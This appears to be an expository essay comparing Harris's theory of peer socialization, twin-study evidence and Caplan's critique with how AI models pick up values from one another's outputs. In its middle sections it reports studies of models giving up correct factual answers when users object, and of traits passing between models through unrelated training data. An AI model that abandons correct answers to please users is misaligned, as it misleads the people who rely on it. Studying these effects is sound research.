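# Peer influence in adolescents as evidence about AI agents that learn from one another

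## The question and its background

Peer influence is a change in one individual's behaviour caused by the behaviour of others of the same standing. A fourteen-year-old whose friends all skip their homework may come to see this as normal and may start skipping it too. AI models now read one another's messages, and developers train them on one another's writing. The question is whether AI agents that learn from one another shape each other's values the way friends can shape a teenager's idea of what is normal, and how strongly.

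An agent here is an AI model set up to act over many steps, often with tools, instructions and stored notes. A model's values are the stable pattern in what it prefers, recommends, refuses and does, whether or not it has inner experience.

In *Where Is the Child's Environment?* (1995), the psychologist Judith Rich Harris argued that parents have no important effect on their child's adult personality. She held that peer groups in childhood and adolescence socialize children for the world outside the home. Psychologists still dispute this, and Harris called her theory of personality development "still largely untested" in *Children Don't Do Things Half Way*, an interview with the website Edge. Any argument from adolescents to AI models is therefore uncertain too.

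### How a language model gets its dispositions

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Most companies keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI released every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example.

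The first and longest stage is pretraining. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a model that trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web. When the model predicts the next token incorrectly, an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. Two shorter rounds follow, one on material chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Training the larger Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and turning it into an assistant took about nine days.

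Those nine days went to post-training, which has three main steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good answers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, and this makes the good answers more likely. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labeled, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. A simple program can score a sum or a piece of code, but open-ended answers are often scored by another model.

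Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, examined which stage of post-training sets a model's values. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models (from Meta and Alibaba) at intervals during training, and classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in the answers came early in supervised fine-tuning. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearing its peak in the first tenth of the run. That probability barely rose when the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, but the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 15 points.

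Later preference tuning on standard data rarely changed these stances. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the better and worse answers in a pair usually take similar positions. Preference tuning on artificial pairs with opposing positions did change the models' stances. They did not study pretraining, which probably matters too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that text about AI in a model's pretraining data can make the model behave better or worse.

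### Weights and context

A model's weights stay fixed between rounds of training, but its behavior still varies between conversations because its output also depends on its context, the text it reads while it works. Context includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or messages that arrive during it. The context is lost when the conversation ends, and the next conversation starts from the same weights. An agent with stored notes can recover part of the earlier context, but only by reading the notes into its new one.

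A friend's remark can sway a teenager on the spot and leave a memory in the same event, so the two effects are not cleanly divided in people. Researchers can separate them in an AI model and measure each.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained copies of a Llama model to side with the majority answers of either Democrats or Republicans on US survey questions, and then tried to flip those answers. Among models that leaned Republican from the first stage of training to the last, a prompt that attributed the opposite answer to some source flipped none of the answers, a prompt that ordered the model to pick the opposite answer flipped 2%, and further fine-tuning flipped 20%. Among models that had been neutral throughout, the same two prompts flipped 21% and 58% of the answers, and fine-tuning flipped 27%. So a prompt can flip more answers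 than fine-tuning when a model has no settled preference. But unlike fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, a prompt has an effect only while it is present.

### Three ways one model can learn from another

The simplest way for one agent to learn from another is to read its messages. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's coding tool in which a lead agent assigns parts of a job to teammates, which work in parallel and coordinate with each other. Each message becomes part of the receiving agent's context. The same happens, with less structure, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Information shared this way is lost when the context ends unless an agent writes it into its notes or a developer later trains on the exchange.

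A model can also train on another model's outputs, which changes its weights. Developers do this deliberately in distillation, where they train one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Other cases are more incidental, as with WildChat, a dataset whose answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality their models picked up from it was probably GPT-3.5's habit of avoiding a position. WildChat also supplies about one in seven examples in the Olmo 3 fine-tuning mix that *Alignment Pretraining* lists (302,406 of roughly 2.1 million).

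Traits can pass along this route without being visible in the text. Liu and colleagues took teacher models with opposite leanings on party, education or religion and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, which covered common sense, exam subjects and school arithmetic. None of the questions asked for an opinion. Students trained on the answers still diverged in the same direction as their teachers, for all three student models and all three test sets. In an extreme form, called subliminal learning, a trait passes through data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers.

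The remaining way for one model to learn from another is through reward. The first model rates the second's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The second model doesn't need to be given any text that the first wrote.

In practice developers mix these last two routes, and it can be hard to tell which one caused a given change in the model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines the preference data behind the smaller Olmo 3 assistant. In 125,000 of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a very small Qwen model wrote every rejected one, with no judge involved. In another 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from those of 23 open models. The researchers measured how often the trained model gave up a correct factual answer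 when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% before preference tuning to 32% after it, although the data contained no examples of a model doing this.

The large Qwen model gives in to users far more often than the small one, and the Olmo model seems to have learned the difference. With the Qwen pairs alone, the rate reached 35%, but it dropped to 0.6% when the labels were swapped so that the small model's answers counted as better. The GPT-4.1 pairs alone produced less than half of the full increase. Blank and colleagues suggest that the judge tends to choose answers from more capable models, which also tend to be more sycophantic. If so, the judge passed on the habits of the models it picked more than any habit of its own. But judges may also favour models of their own lineage, as they did in work that *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) cites.

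This result is in slight tension with the finding that preference tuning rarely changes a model's values. But one team measured stances on political topics and the other measured firmness under pressure, and pairs of answers that agree about immigration can still differ in other ways.

In most of these cases, influence also runs in one direction, from a larger or older model to a smaller or newer one, which looks more like schooling than friendship. Agents in a team that read each other's messages come closer to being peers, but the messages alone change only each agent's context.

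### Two meanings of a shared training population

Models can share a training population in the sense that they learn from common data. Ettinger and colleagues note that their pretraining text comes largely from the same types of sources that other open models use. Two models trained on similar text may give the same answers without either having influenced the other, just as two teenagers from one town may share an accent without having met.

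The phrase can also mean mutual learning, in which the models learn from one another's outputs. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes AI systems as increasingly trained in this way. Under mutual learning, a habit that appears in one model can spread to the rest.

One way to tell common origin from peer influence is to change a single model and watch the others. The change should spread to the others if the models learn from one another, but it won't if they only share a source. Real cases often involve both. If two companies fine-tune on WildChat, their models will probably grow more alike. That similarity comes from a common origin, since neither model learned from the other, but both learned from GPT-3.5 through that data.

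### When an analogy counts as evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows that counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because many of them have no bearing on the conclusion. It uses cases like Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they go round the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. Those similarities are real but hardly support the conclusion. Mary Hesse, who wrote on analogy in science, required a causal link between the known similarities and the feature being inferred. Paul Bartha's later account requires a clear connection of this kind in the familiar case, and no critical difference that would stop it from holding in the new one.

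For peer influence in adolescents to be evidence about AI agents, the causal steps have to match. Suppose a teenager notices what friends do, wants their approval, copies them and repeats the behaviour until it becomes a habit. To expect the same of AI agents, we need reason to think that they go through these steps, or others that have the same effect, and not just that two models end up alike.

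Similar outcomes can mislead researchers about whether models and people make choices in the same way. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium product, with a hint that the purchase was either a treat or a routine errand. Every model chose the premium product more often after the treat hint, as people do. The theory of human choice they tested explains this by saying that the hint makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and hint that the researchers could analyse showed both shifts, though this comparison depends on the theory being right. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point about Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from human behaviour. In some cases, models without that training matched people about as well as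 Centaur did when given only a description of the task, so a good match does not show that a model works the way a mind does.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, also distinguishes populations by how much of a relevant factor they have, how strongly that factor acts, and whether the causal path exists at all. Agents might meet more peers than teenagers do, which is a difference in amount and fairly easy to allow for. Each contact might influence them less. Or peers might not influence agents through a wish to belong at all, and then adjusting the numbers would not help.

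Checking every causal step in AI models would take so much knowledge of AI models that the evidence on adolescents would no longer be needed. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle. *Models and mechanisms*, which deals with inference from animals to humans, proposes comparative process tracing as a solution. As Khosrowi explains the method, researchers work out the mechanism in the familiar case and then compare the two cases only at late stages that every effect must pass through. A peer can have a lasting influence on an AI agent only through its weights or saved notes, so those are the obvious places to look. Khosrowi doubts that the method helps much in predicting the effects of changes nobody has made yet, and letting large populations of agents learn from one another for years is partly such a change.

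A weaker analogy can still suggest experiments. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no causal link between those properties and electricity's attraction to pointed metal, but he called for an experiment to test whether lightning was attracted to it too. Evidence on teenagers can suggest experiments on AI models in the same way. These experiments are often practical, because a researcher can train two copies of one model with different peers and compare them.

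Five components of peer influence need to be compared separately, because adolescents and AI models may be alike in some and not in others.

| Part | In adolescents | In AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Common origin | Friends often share a school and a town, and people choose friends who already resemble them | Developers train different models on much the same text |
| Conformity in the moment | A teenager goes along with the group while the group is there | A model changes its answer after reading other models' answers |
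| Lasting learning | The behaviour continues when the friends are absent | Training on another model's outputs, or on its judgments, changes the weights |
| Identity over time | One person belongs to known groups for years | An agent may lose its context after each task, and many agents may run on one set of weights |
| Supervision | Parents set rules and keep an eye on friendships | Developers choose the data, test the models and monitor their use |

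## Harris's theory that children are socialized by their peer groups

Harris spent years writing child development textbooks, in which she taught students that genes and parents make children what they are. She told Workman (2016), in *When life hands you a lemon, just bite in*, that she came to doubt the influence of parents because studies with some control for heredity found that the home had little or no effect on how children turned out. Genes could not explain everything either, so she looked for an influence outside the home. She proposed group socialization theory, according to which children acquire their public behaviour and norms by identifying with a peer group.

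Socialization here means that children take on the behaviour their culture approves of, which makes them more alike. Personality means the lasting ways in which people differ. Harris's 1995 paper used "personality" for both, which she admitted was a mistake in *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments* (2000).

The term "peer group" also caused confusion. Harris told Workman that readers had taken it to mean friends, and that she should have written "social category" or "reference group". She meant a category such as girls or teenagers, whose members need not gather in one place or even know each other. A child can identify with a group that rejects her. So a study of whether a teenager starts smoking because a best friend smokes does not directly test Harris's theory.

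### Separate learning at home and outside it

Harris's theory starts from the claim that children learn separately how to behave at home and outside it, and do not automatically carry habits from one setting to the other. Harris compares this to code-switching, in which a bilingual speaker changes language to suit the company. A girl whose older brother bosses her around at home would be at a disadvantage if she expected the same from her classmates. In fact, younger siblings are no more likely than firstborns to give way to their peers.

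Harris allows that some behavior learned at home carries over to other settings. A child in an unfamiliar place relies on whatever earlier experience seems most similar, and needs repeated experience there to learn something new. If a habit from home also works outside, the child keeps it. As children get older, what they learned outside takes precedence over what they learned at home and eventually becomes part of the adult personality.

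Several older findings fit this claim. In the 1920s Hartshorne and May tempted children to lie or cheat at home, in school and on the playground, and found that a child's honesty in one place correlated only weakly with honesty in another. Another team watched school-age children with their parents and with their peers, and counted how often they were hostile, uncooperative or bossy. The correlation between the two settings was 0.19. Harris thinks genes could explain all of that correlation, since a child born quarrelsome will tend to quarrel everywhere.

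She also uses the claim to reconcile two studies of spanking from 1997. One found that children whose mothers often spanked them became more aggressive over two years, but the other found no such overall tendency. The first relied on mothers' reports and the second on children's reports of fights at school, so Harris concludes that spanking affects behaviour only at home. But the studies also asked different people, which alone could have produced different answers.

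Experiments are a better test. Harris predicts that training parents can improve children's behaviour at home but not at school. Forgatch and DeGarmo (1999) randomly assigned single mothers to parent training or to a control group. Teachers who didn't know which group each child was in rated the children, and their ratings of the two groups did not differ. The researchers still reported a benefit, because children did better at school when their mothers' parenting had improved. Harris objected that this comparison gives up the advantage of random assignment, since mothers who improve may differ genetically from mothers who don't.

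Later evidence from the same families is less favourable to Harris's theory. In 2009 Forgatch and colleagues reported a nine-year follow-up in which the sons of the trained mothers had fewer arrests. The training may have worked partly by changing which friends the boys had, an explanation Harris could accept. But something parents did at home still seems to have affected their sons' behaviour elsewhere.

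### Joining a group and becoming like it

Children cannot learn public behaviour just by copying their parents, because every society expects children to behave differently from adults. They first have to work out what kind of person they are. Harris took this idea from the social psychologist John Turner, who called it self-categorization. A child sorts people into categories such as child and adult or boy and girl, decides which one she belongs to, and takes on its attitudes and behaviour. The category that matters can change from moment to moment, so a girl may think of herself as a child when a teacher walks in and as a girl when boys walk in.

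Identifying with a group has three effects, which Harris described in her Edge interview.

- In assimilation, members become more like one another. Harris thinks this usually happens without peer pressure, because people adjust to their group automatically and often without noticing. She makes an exception for cases such as timid boys, whom other boys pick on until they learn to master their timidity.
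- In contrast, the differences between groups grow. Boys act most boyish and girls most girlish on the playground, where each group can see the other.
- In differentiation, members become less alike in some respects, as they compete for status and settle into roles such as the group's clown.

Assimilation and differentiation can happen at the same time. A boy may adopt his group's slang and its contempt for homework while becoming known as its daredevil. Assimilation and contrast are strongest when children think of themselves as members of a group, which they do most when another group is present.

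Critics have objected that children choose friends who already resemble them, so similarity within a group does not show that its members influenced one another. Harris treats this selection as a premise of her theory. She argues that children identify with a group because its members seem to be like them, and then become more like them. Her reply is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a researcher who finds a group of similar children still has to show that they grew more similar after joining.

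To explain why children care about groups at all, Harris also assumes four inborn motives, which she thinks humans share with other primates. EBSCO's *Socialization in Families* (2019) lists them among the assumptions of her 1995 paper. People are disposed to join a group and favour it, which makes assimilation possible; to fear or attack strangers, which contributes to contrast; to seek status within their group, which leads to differentiation; and to form close relationships with particular individuals. The last motive accounts for a child's bonds with parents and friends, which Harris considers important for happiness but not a means of socialization.

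### The majority filter

Children arrive at nursery school with habits from home, so parents must have some effect on what the group does. According to Harris, children transfer behaviour from home to the peer group only if most of the group's members share it and approve of it. If eighteen of twenty children come from homes where people shake hands with visitors, handshaking can become normal in the group, and the other two will probably pick it up there even if their parents never do it. If only one child brings a particular habit from home, that child will keep it at home.

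In Harris's theory, culture passes from the parents' group to the children's group rather than from each parent to each child. The children also reject parts of adult culture and add inventions of their own.

The influence of peers is hard to distinguish from that of parents, because most families live among others like themselves. An American child of English-speaking parents speaks English whether she learned it from them or from her classmates. Researchers can separate the two explanations only by studying children whose homes differ from those of their peers. Harris cites a study in which African American children in low-income neighbourhoods tended to be more aggressive than European American children. In mostly middle-class European American neighbourhoods, there was no significant difference. This pattern is consistent with children adopting the norms of their peers, but it does not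 prove that they do, because families in different neighbourhoods also differ in other ways.

### Immigrant children and their accents

Harris's favourite evidence comes from language, because genes cannot explain why a child speaks with a different accent from her parents.

The children of immigrants usually end up speaking like their peers. They may go on using their parents' language at home, but the language of the neighbourhood becomes the one they think in as adults, and they speak it without a foreign accent. Harris said in her interview with Edge that this starts by nursery-school age, when children still spend more time with their parents than with other children. They bring the nursery-school accent home rather than taking the home accent to school. If children copied the speech they heard most, we would expect them to keep the home accent at that age.

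There are exceptions. People who move after puberty usually keep an accent, which suggests that the age at which they learn the language matters as well as their peers. Children in a neighbourhood with many immigrants from one country may also keep an accent, but Harris counts this as support for her theory because their peers have the same accent.

Baron-Cohen and Staunton (1994) studied children and young adults with autism whose mothers spoke English with a foreign accent. Of these, 83% had kept their mother's accent, while their brothers and sisters without autism had not. Baron-Cohen and Staunton attributed this to a missing "drive to identify with peers". That supports Harris's view that children must want to be like their peers, not just hear them, to take on their accent. But the finding does not settle the matter, because autistic children may also spend less time talking with other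 children, or hear and produce speech sounds differently.

Language may also be an unusually favourable case for the theory. A child who speaks only her parents' language cannot talk to her classmates, so she has a practical reason to learn theirs. She has no such reason to give up her parents' religion or their views on honesty. Accent is stronger evidence than language, because other children would still understand her if she kept her mother's accent. Even so, evidence about pronunciation only weakly supports a claim about values.

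### The Hawaiian creole

The linguist Derek Bickerton studied people in Hawaii whose parents had come from many countries around 1900 to work there. Adults who had no common language communicated in a pidgin, a makeshift language with little fixed grammar. The children grew up speaking a creole, a full language with regular grammar. Harris reports that Bickerton interviewed them as adults and found no trace of their parents' languages in their speech. She concluded that they had created the creole in their childhood peer groups. They could not have learned it from the adults around them, who did not speak it.

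Harris sees this as a striking case of a children's group producing its own culture. Bickerton was interested instead in the grammar, which he thought children could build from such poor material because they are born with one.

Later linguists have challenged his account of the creole's history. Sarah Roberts found in written records from the period that the first generation born in Hawaii mostly grew up bilingual, speaking their parents' language as well as the pidgin. The creole stabilized largely among the next generation. Jeff Siegel traced some of its features to Portuguese and Cantonese, which many of the immigrants spoke.

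These findings weaken the claim that one generation of children made a language with no help from adults, and they contradict the claim that the parents' languages left no trace. They count less against the majority filter. Large groups of parents spoke Portuguese and Cantonese, so many children would have brought the same features to the group, and by Harris's account such features can survive. The children of Hawaii ended up with a common language that their grandparents had not spoken, but the language took longer to form than Bickerton thought, and adults contributed to it.

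### British boarding schools

Harris also used the example of upper-class British boys of earlier generations. Nannies and governesses looked after them until about the age of eight, after which they went to boarding school and were home only for the holidays. They saw little of their fathers, yet they grew up with their fathers' accents and manners. Harris argued that they learned these from other boys at school, as their fathers had.

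The example clearly illustrates transmission from group to group, but it is weak evidence. No one assigned boys to these schools at random. The schools admitted boys of one class, and masters worked hard to turn them into gentlemen. The boys also knew from the start what sort of men their families expected them to become. Harris's theory can explain the resemblance, but so can a theory that gives more weight to teachers or family expectations.

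### Robbers Cave

Most studies of children's groups cannot separate influence from selection, so Harris relied little on them. She gave more weight to Robbers Cave, an experiment that Muzafer Sherif and colleagues ran in 1954 at a summer camp in Oklahoma. They chose 22 boys who were as alike as possible and divided them arbitrarily into two groups, which called themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The Rattlers came to see themselves as tough and manly, and the Eagles as pure and religious. When the groups met and competed, they fought and raided each other.

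The boys did not choose their groups, so selection cannot explain why the two groups developed different norms. That makes Robbers Cave the most direct evidence for contrast among Harris's cases. But it is only one comparison between two groups, and the adults set up the contests that made the boys rivals. In her 2018 book *The Lost Boys*, Gina Perry described an earlier camp of Sherif's where the boys had made friends before the staff divided them, and would not turn on each other even though the staff tried to provoke them. Dividing children into groups may therefore not be enough to produce contrast.

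Harris also found some support in ordinary classrooms. Thomas Kindermann (1993) followed children over a school year and found that those who moved from a clique of high achievers to one of low achievers became less interested in schoolwork, while those who moved the other way became more interested. A child's intelligence and the parents' attitudes would not have changed much in a few months. But a child who is already losing interest in school may switch cliques for that reason, so selection could still account for part of the shift.

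### The revision in *No Two Alike*

Assimilation makes children more alike, so it cannot explain why they remain so different. Identical twins who grow up together have the same genes and the same home, and often belong to the same peer group, yet their personalities differ. In 1995 Harris attributed these differences to differentiation within the group. She had called this part of her theory largely untested, and she later told Lehrer (2009), in *Do Parents Matter?*, that the original theory explained socialization well but personality poorly.

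In her second book, *No Two Alike* (2006), Harris attributes the two jobs to different parts of the mind. She proposes three systems, each of which evolved for a different purpose and collects a different kind of information.

| System | What it keeps track of | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Particular people and how each of them behaves | Different behaviour toward different people |
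| Socialization | The average behaviour of each social category | Members of a category become more alike |
| Status | How other people see oneself compared with one's rivals | Members of a category become more different |

The socialization system ignores individuals, so a child can absorb the norms of a category without getting to know anyone in it. Through the status system, a child learns what she is good at compared with her peers, which leads her to compete in those areas. In *Irreconcilable Differences*, a review of the book, Saletan (2006) explains how this can magnify small, even accidental, differences. If classmates think one twin is slightly funnier, she may put more effort into being funny, and they will then see her as funnier still.

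Harris had a little evidence that a child's status among peers has lasting effects on personality. A 1957 study compared boys who matured early with boys who matured late and were smaller than most of their peers throughout childhood. The two groups ended up almost equal in height, but as adults the early developers were more dominant and relaxed, and the late developers were more impulsive and touchy. Harris thinks the small boys' low status caused the difference, and she says the study badly needs repeating. She had only anecdotes to support the idea that the labels children give one another have lasting effects.

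Reviewers liked *No Two Alike* but doubted this part. Rebollo (2006) thought the theory difficult, though not impossible, to test, and suggested that differences in how genes are switched on and off might also explain why twins differ. In *Has Harris Done It Again?*, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that Harris's explanation relies on chance events to start the process, and asks why chance events that affect status should matter more than others. He adds that twins may belong to different subcultures, in which case socialization could also make them different.

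### What the theory predicts

Harris wrote about children, but most of her claims can be restated for any population of learners.

1. What a learner picks up in one familiar setting should change its behaviour there and have little effect in another. Whatever it was born with should show in both.
2. A habit that most newcomers bring to a group should survive, and a habit that only one of them brings should disappear from public behaviour. Harris told Lehrer that one or two children from a different background adopt the ways of their classmates, but that five or six form a group of their own and stay as they were. If so, a small increase in the number of newcomers could have a large effect.
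3. Two groups that start out alike should develop different norms, and any existing difference between them should widen, especially when each is aware of the other. Harris expected for this reason that treating antisocial teenagers together would make them worse, and she cites a 1999 paper in support.
4. A learner should follow the norms of the category it identifies with, even if it never meets the members. Without an inclination to identify with others, it should not.
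5. The typical behaviour of the category should have more effect on a learner's public behaviour than the behaviour of one close companion.
6. Members should grow more alike in their norms and less alike in their roles. Even two learners that are identical at the start should grow apart as the rest of the group treats them differently.
7. What a learner takes from its group while young should remain after the group has gone.

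The second and seventh predictions could also come true if learners had no sense of belonging and copied whatever they met most often. The fourth better distinguishes this explanation from Harris's. A researcher could expose learners equally to two groups and tell them they belong to one. Copying mainly their own group would show that identification matters, as Harris claims, while copying both equally would mean that exposure is enough to explain what they learn.

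## What twin and adoption studies say about parents and peers

Harris turned to peers because twin and adoption studies seemed to rule out parental influence. Whether that reasoning is sound depends on what those studies measured.

### Dividing the variance

Behaviour geneticists divide variance, a measure of how much people in a population differ from one another, into three shares that add up to 1. Heritability (h²) is the share associated with genetic differences. Shared environment (c²) is the share associated with whatever, apart from genes, makes people raised in the same home alike. Non-shared environment (e²) is the remainder.

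Identical twins have the same genes and usually the same home, so their correlation on a trait should equal h² + c². Fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so their correlation should equal ½h² + c². Rearranging these gives:

- h² = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)
- c² = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation
- e² = 1 − identical correlation

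Suppose identical twins correlate 0.50 on some trait and fraternal twins 0.25. Genes then account for 2 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.50 of the variance, shared environment accounts for 2 × 0.25 − 0.50 = 0, and everything else accounts for the remaining 0.50. If the fraternal twins had correlated 0.40, genes would account for 0.20 and shared environment for 0.30.

Adoption offers a more direct estimate. Unrelated children who grow up together have only their environment in common, so their correlation equals c².

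The twin formulas assume that the effects of genes add up, and that identical twins' experiences are no more alike than fraternal twins', except where their genes lead them into similar ones. If people treat identical twins more alike just because they are identical, the formulas overestimate heritability and underestimate the effect of shared environment.

### The size of each share

In 2000 Harris estimated that genes account for 35% to 65% of the variation in most outcomes and the home for 0 to 10%. *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) later combined 2,748 publications, nearly every twin study of complex traits up to 2012. Across 17,804 traits, the average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins. The formulas then give estimates of 60% for genes and 4% for shared environment.

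The original researchers had reported a higher average for shared environment, 0.17. Polderman and colleagues attribute the difference to how researchers choose their models. Researchers include shared environment in the model when fraternal twins are more than half as alike as identical twins. When they are less than half as alike, the formula gives a negative number for shared environment, so researchers switch to a model that leaves it out. Those cases then count as zero instead of as negative numbers, which raises the average.

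The psychologist Eric Turkheimer had not believed anyone could carry out such a synthesis, and in *The Heritability of Everything* (2015) he was ambivalent about the result. An average that covers both eye structure and social values is hard to interpret. The table applies the formulas to the twin correlations for some of the traits closest to Harris's subject.

| Trait | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes | Shared environment | Remainder |
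|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | about 0 | 0.53 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Disorders from alcohol use | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Disorders from tobacco use | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The findings on personality fit Harris's account almost perfectly, but those on social values do not. Identical twins are only slightly more alike in their values than fraternal twins, which suggests that the environment twins share while growing up has a considerable effect on their values. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 45 fraternal correlations, but Polderman and colleagues also name religion and education as traits on which shared environment seems to have a substantial effect.

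The genetic share of personality differences is uncertain. *Heritability of personality*, a meta-analysis, puts it at 0.47 in twin studies and 0.22 in family and adoption studies. A lower genetic share would not necessarily mean that the home matters more, because the difference could belong to the variation that neither genes nor the shared home explains.

### What the remainder contains

Genes and parents leave about half of the variance in personality unexplained. Discover's *You are your peers (sort of)* describes Harris as arguing that peer groups account for this remainder, which the article puts at 40%. That figure comes from subtracting the shares attributed to genes and parents, not from measuring peers. The remainder covers anything that makes one twin differ from the other, such as an illness, a good teacher or a different set of friends. It also includes measurement error, because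 an unreliable questionnaire makes twins look less alike than they are.

David Reiss and colleagues followed 720 pairs of adolescent siblings, including twins and stepsiblings, for three years. According to Harris, they found that parents did treat their children differently, but mostly in response to genetic differences between them. Neither this unequal treatment nor lopsided relationships between the siblings explained the remaining variation. This rules out two explanations but doesn't show that peers are responsible. In *Do MZ twins have discordant experiences of friendship?*, Asbury, Moran and Plomin (2017) still treated peer relationships as one possible source of the variation, and interviewed identical twins to generate hypotheses.

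Peer influence also need not end up in the remainder at all. Where it appears depends on how children come by their peers.

| Kind of peer influence | Where it appears in a twin study |
|---|---|
| Siblings have similar peers because of where their family lives | Shared environment |
| A child's inherited temperament leads to a certain kind of friend | Genes |
| One twin happens to find different friends, or a different place in the same group | Remainder |
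| Every child in the sample receives the same influence | Nowhere |

Genes affect the choice of friends. Kenneth Kendler and colleagues asked roughly 1,800 pairs of male twins how deviant their peers were from mid-childhood to early adulthood. Kendler told VCU News (2007) that inherited temperament matters more in the choice of friends as people leave home. If those friends then change someone's behaviour, the change will appear as a genetic effect in a twin study.

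### Caplan's argument

The economist Bryan Caplan accepts Harris's evidence about parents but argues that it also undermines her claim about peers. In *Harris’ Major Malfunction*, a post on his blog Bet On It, he points out that shared environment includes a family's indirect effects as well as its direct ones. Parents strongly influence who their children's peers are by choosing where to live and where their children go to school. If peers strongly affected how children turn out, children from the same home would be more alike for that reason, even if their parents had no direct effect on them. The effect of shared environment is small, so Caplan concludes that the effect of peers must be small too.

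If families strongly affect who a child's peers are, and peers strongly affect the child, the total effect of the family must be large unless something cancels it out. One reader replied that this is only a matter of definition, because people do not normally think of choosing a neighbourhood as parenting. The reader proposed comparing the effect of peers with the family held constant to the effect of the family with peers held constant. But defining parenting more narrowly does not change the family's total effect.

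A better reply is that siblings may not have very similar peers. Suppose peers account for a share p of the variance, and siblings' experiences of peers correlate at r for reasons other than genes. Peers then add r × p to the shared-environment estimate. If that estimate is 0.04, p can be at most 0.08 when r is 0.5, but as high as 0.40 when r is 0.1.

Harris's theory implies different values of r for different kinds of influence. Siblings, and especially twins, usually grow up among children with similar norms, so r should be high for norms. Caplan's argument is therefore strong against the idea that neighbourhood peers' norms produce differences in personality, and against the advice, which Discover draws from Harris's theory, to buy a house in a good community for the sake of the peers. But one twin can be the leader of a group and the other its clown, so r may be close to zero for status.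 Caplan's argument is therefore weak against Harris's account of personality, which relies on status.

Adolescent delinquency is a useful comparison because shared environment has a substantial effect on it. Harris cites the psychologist David Rowe, who found that two siblings are more likely to be both delinquent or both law-abiding if they are close in age and spend a lot of time together. She takes this as a sign that they belong to the same peer group. If she is right, peer influence does show up as an effect of shared environment when it matters, as Caplan says it should. But the siblings may also be influencing each other directly.

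### The Korean adoptees

Caplan's main example is a study of Korean children whom the American agency Holt International Children's Services placed with families in the United States. In *How Large Are the Effects from Changes in Family Environment?*, Sacerdote (2007) explains that Holt assigned children to approved families on a first-come, first-served basis. Parents could not choose a child, although families with only boys or only girls could ask for a child of the opposite sex. Children's height and weight on entering Holt's care were unrelated to their adoptive parents' income or education, as we would expect if assignment was close to random.

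Sacerdote surveyed the families once the children had grown up. Years of schooling correlated at 0.16 between adoptive siblings and 0.38 between biological siblings, which implies that shared environment accounts for 0.16 of the variance and genes for 0.44. Shared environment accounted for 0.14 of the variance in log income, 0.34 of the variance in whether a person drank alcohol, and almost none of the variance in height.

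The effect of family environment is easy to underestimate from its 0.16 share of the variance, because variance is a squared quantity. The square root of 0.16 is 0.4. Years of schooling had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 2.15, so a family environment one standard deviation better adds roughly 0.4 × 2.15, or 0.85 years. Sacerdote also directly compared adoptees in two kinds of family. Those whose parents both had degrees and had no more than three children got 0.75 more years of schooling than those in families with at least four children where neither parent had a degree, and were 16 percentage points more likely to finish four years of college.

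Sacerdote calls these effects large. Caplan disagrees in *Adjective-Coefficient Disconnect in Sacerdote*, also on Bet On It, because an extra year of schooling for the mother adds only about a month to the child's and has no significant effect on the child's income. They agree on the numbers, but Caplan is considering the effect of one more year of a mother's education, while Sacerdote is comparing very different homes.

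They also disagree about what the results mean for Harris's theory. Caplan thinks the family's small share leaves little room for peer effects, while Sacerdote thinks the family effects are too large for Harris's account of parents to be right. Sacerdote found no significant effect of the local area's average income, education level or population density, though he admits that this may be a weak test. He also argues that if the family effects worked only through peers, peer effects would have to be orders of magnitude larger than careful studies have found.

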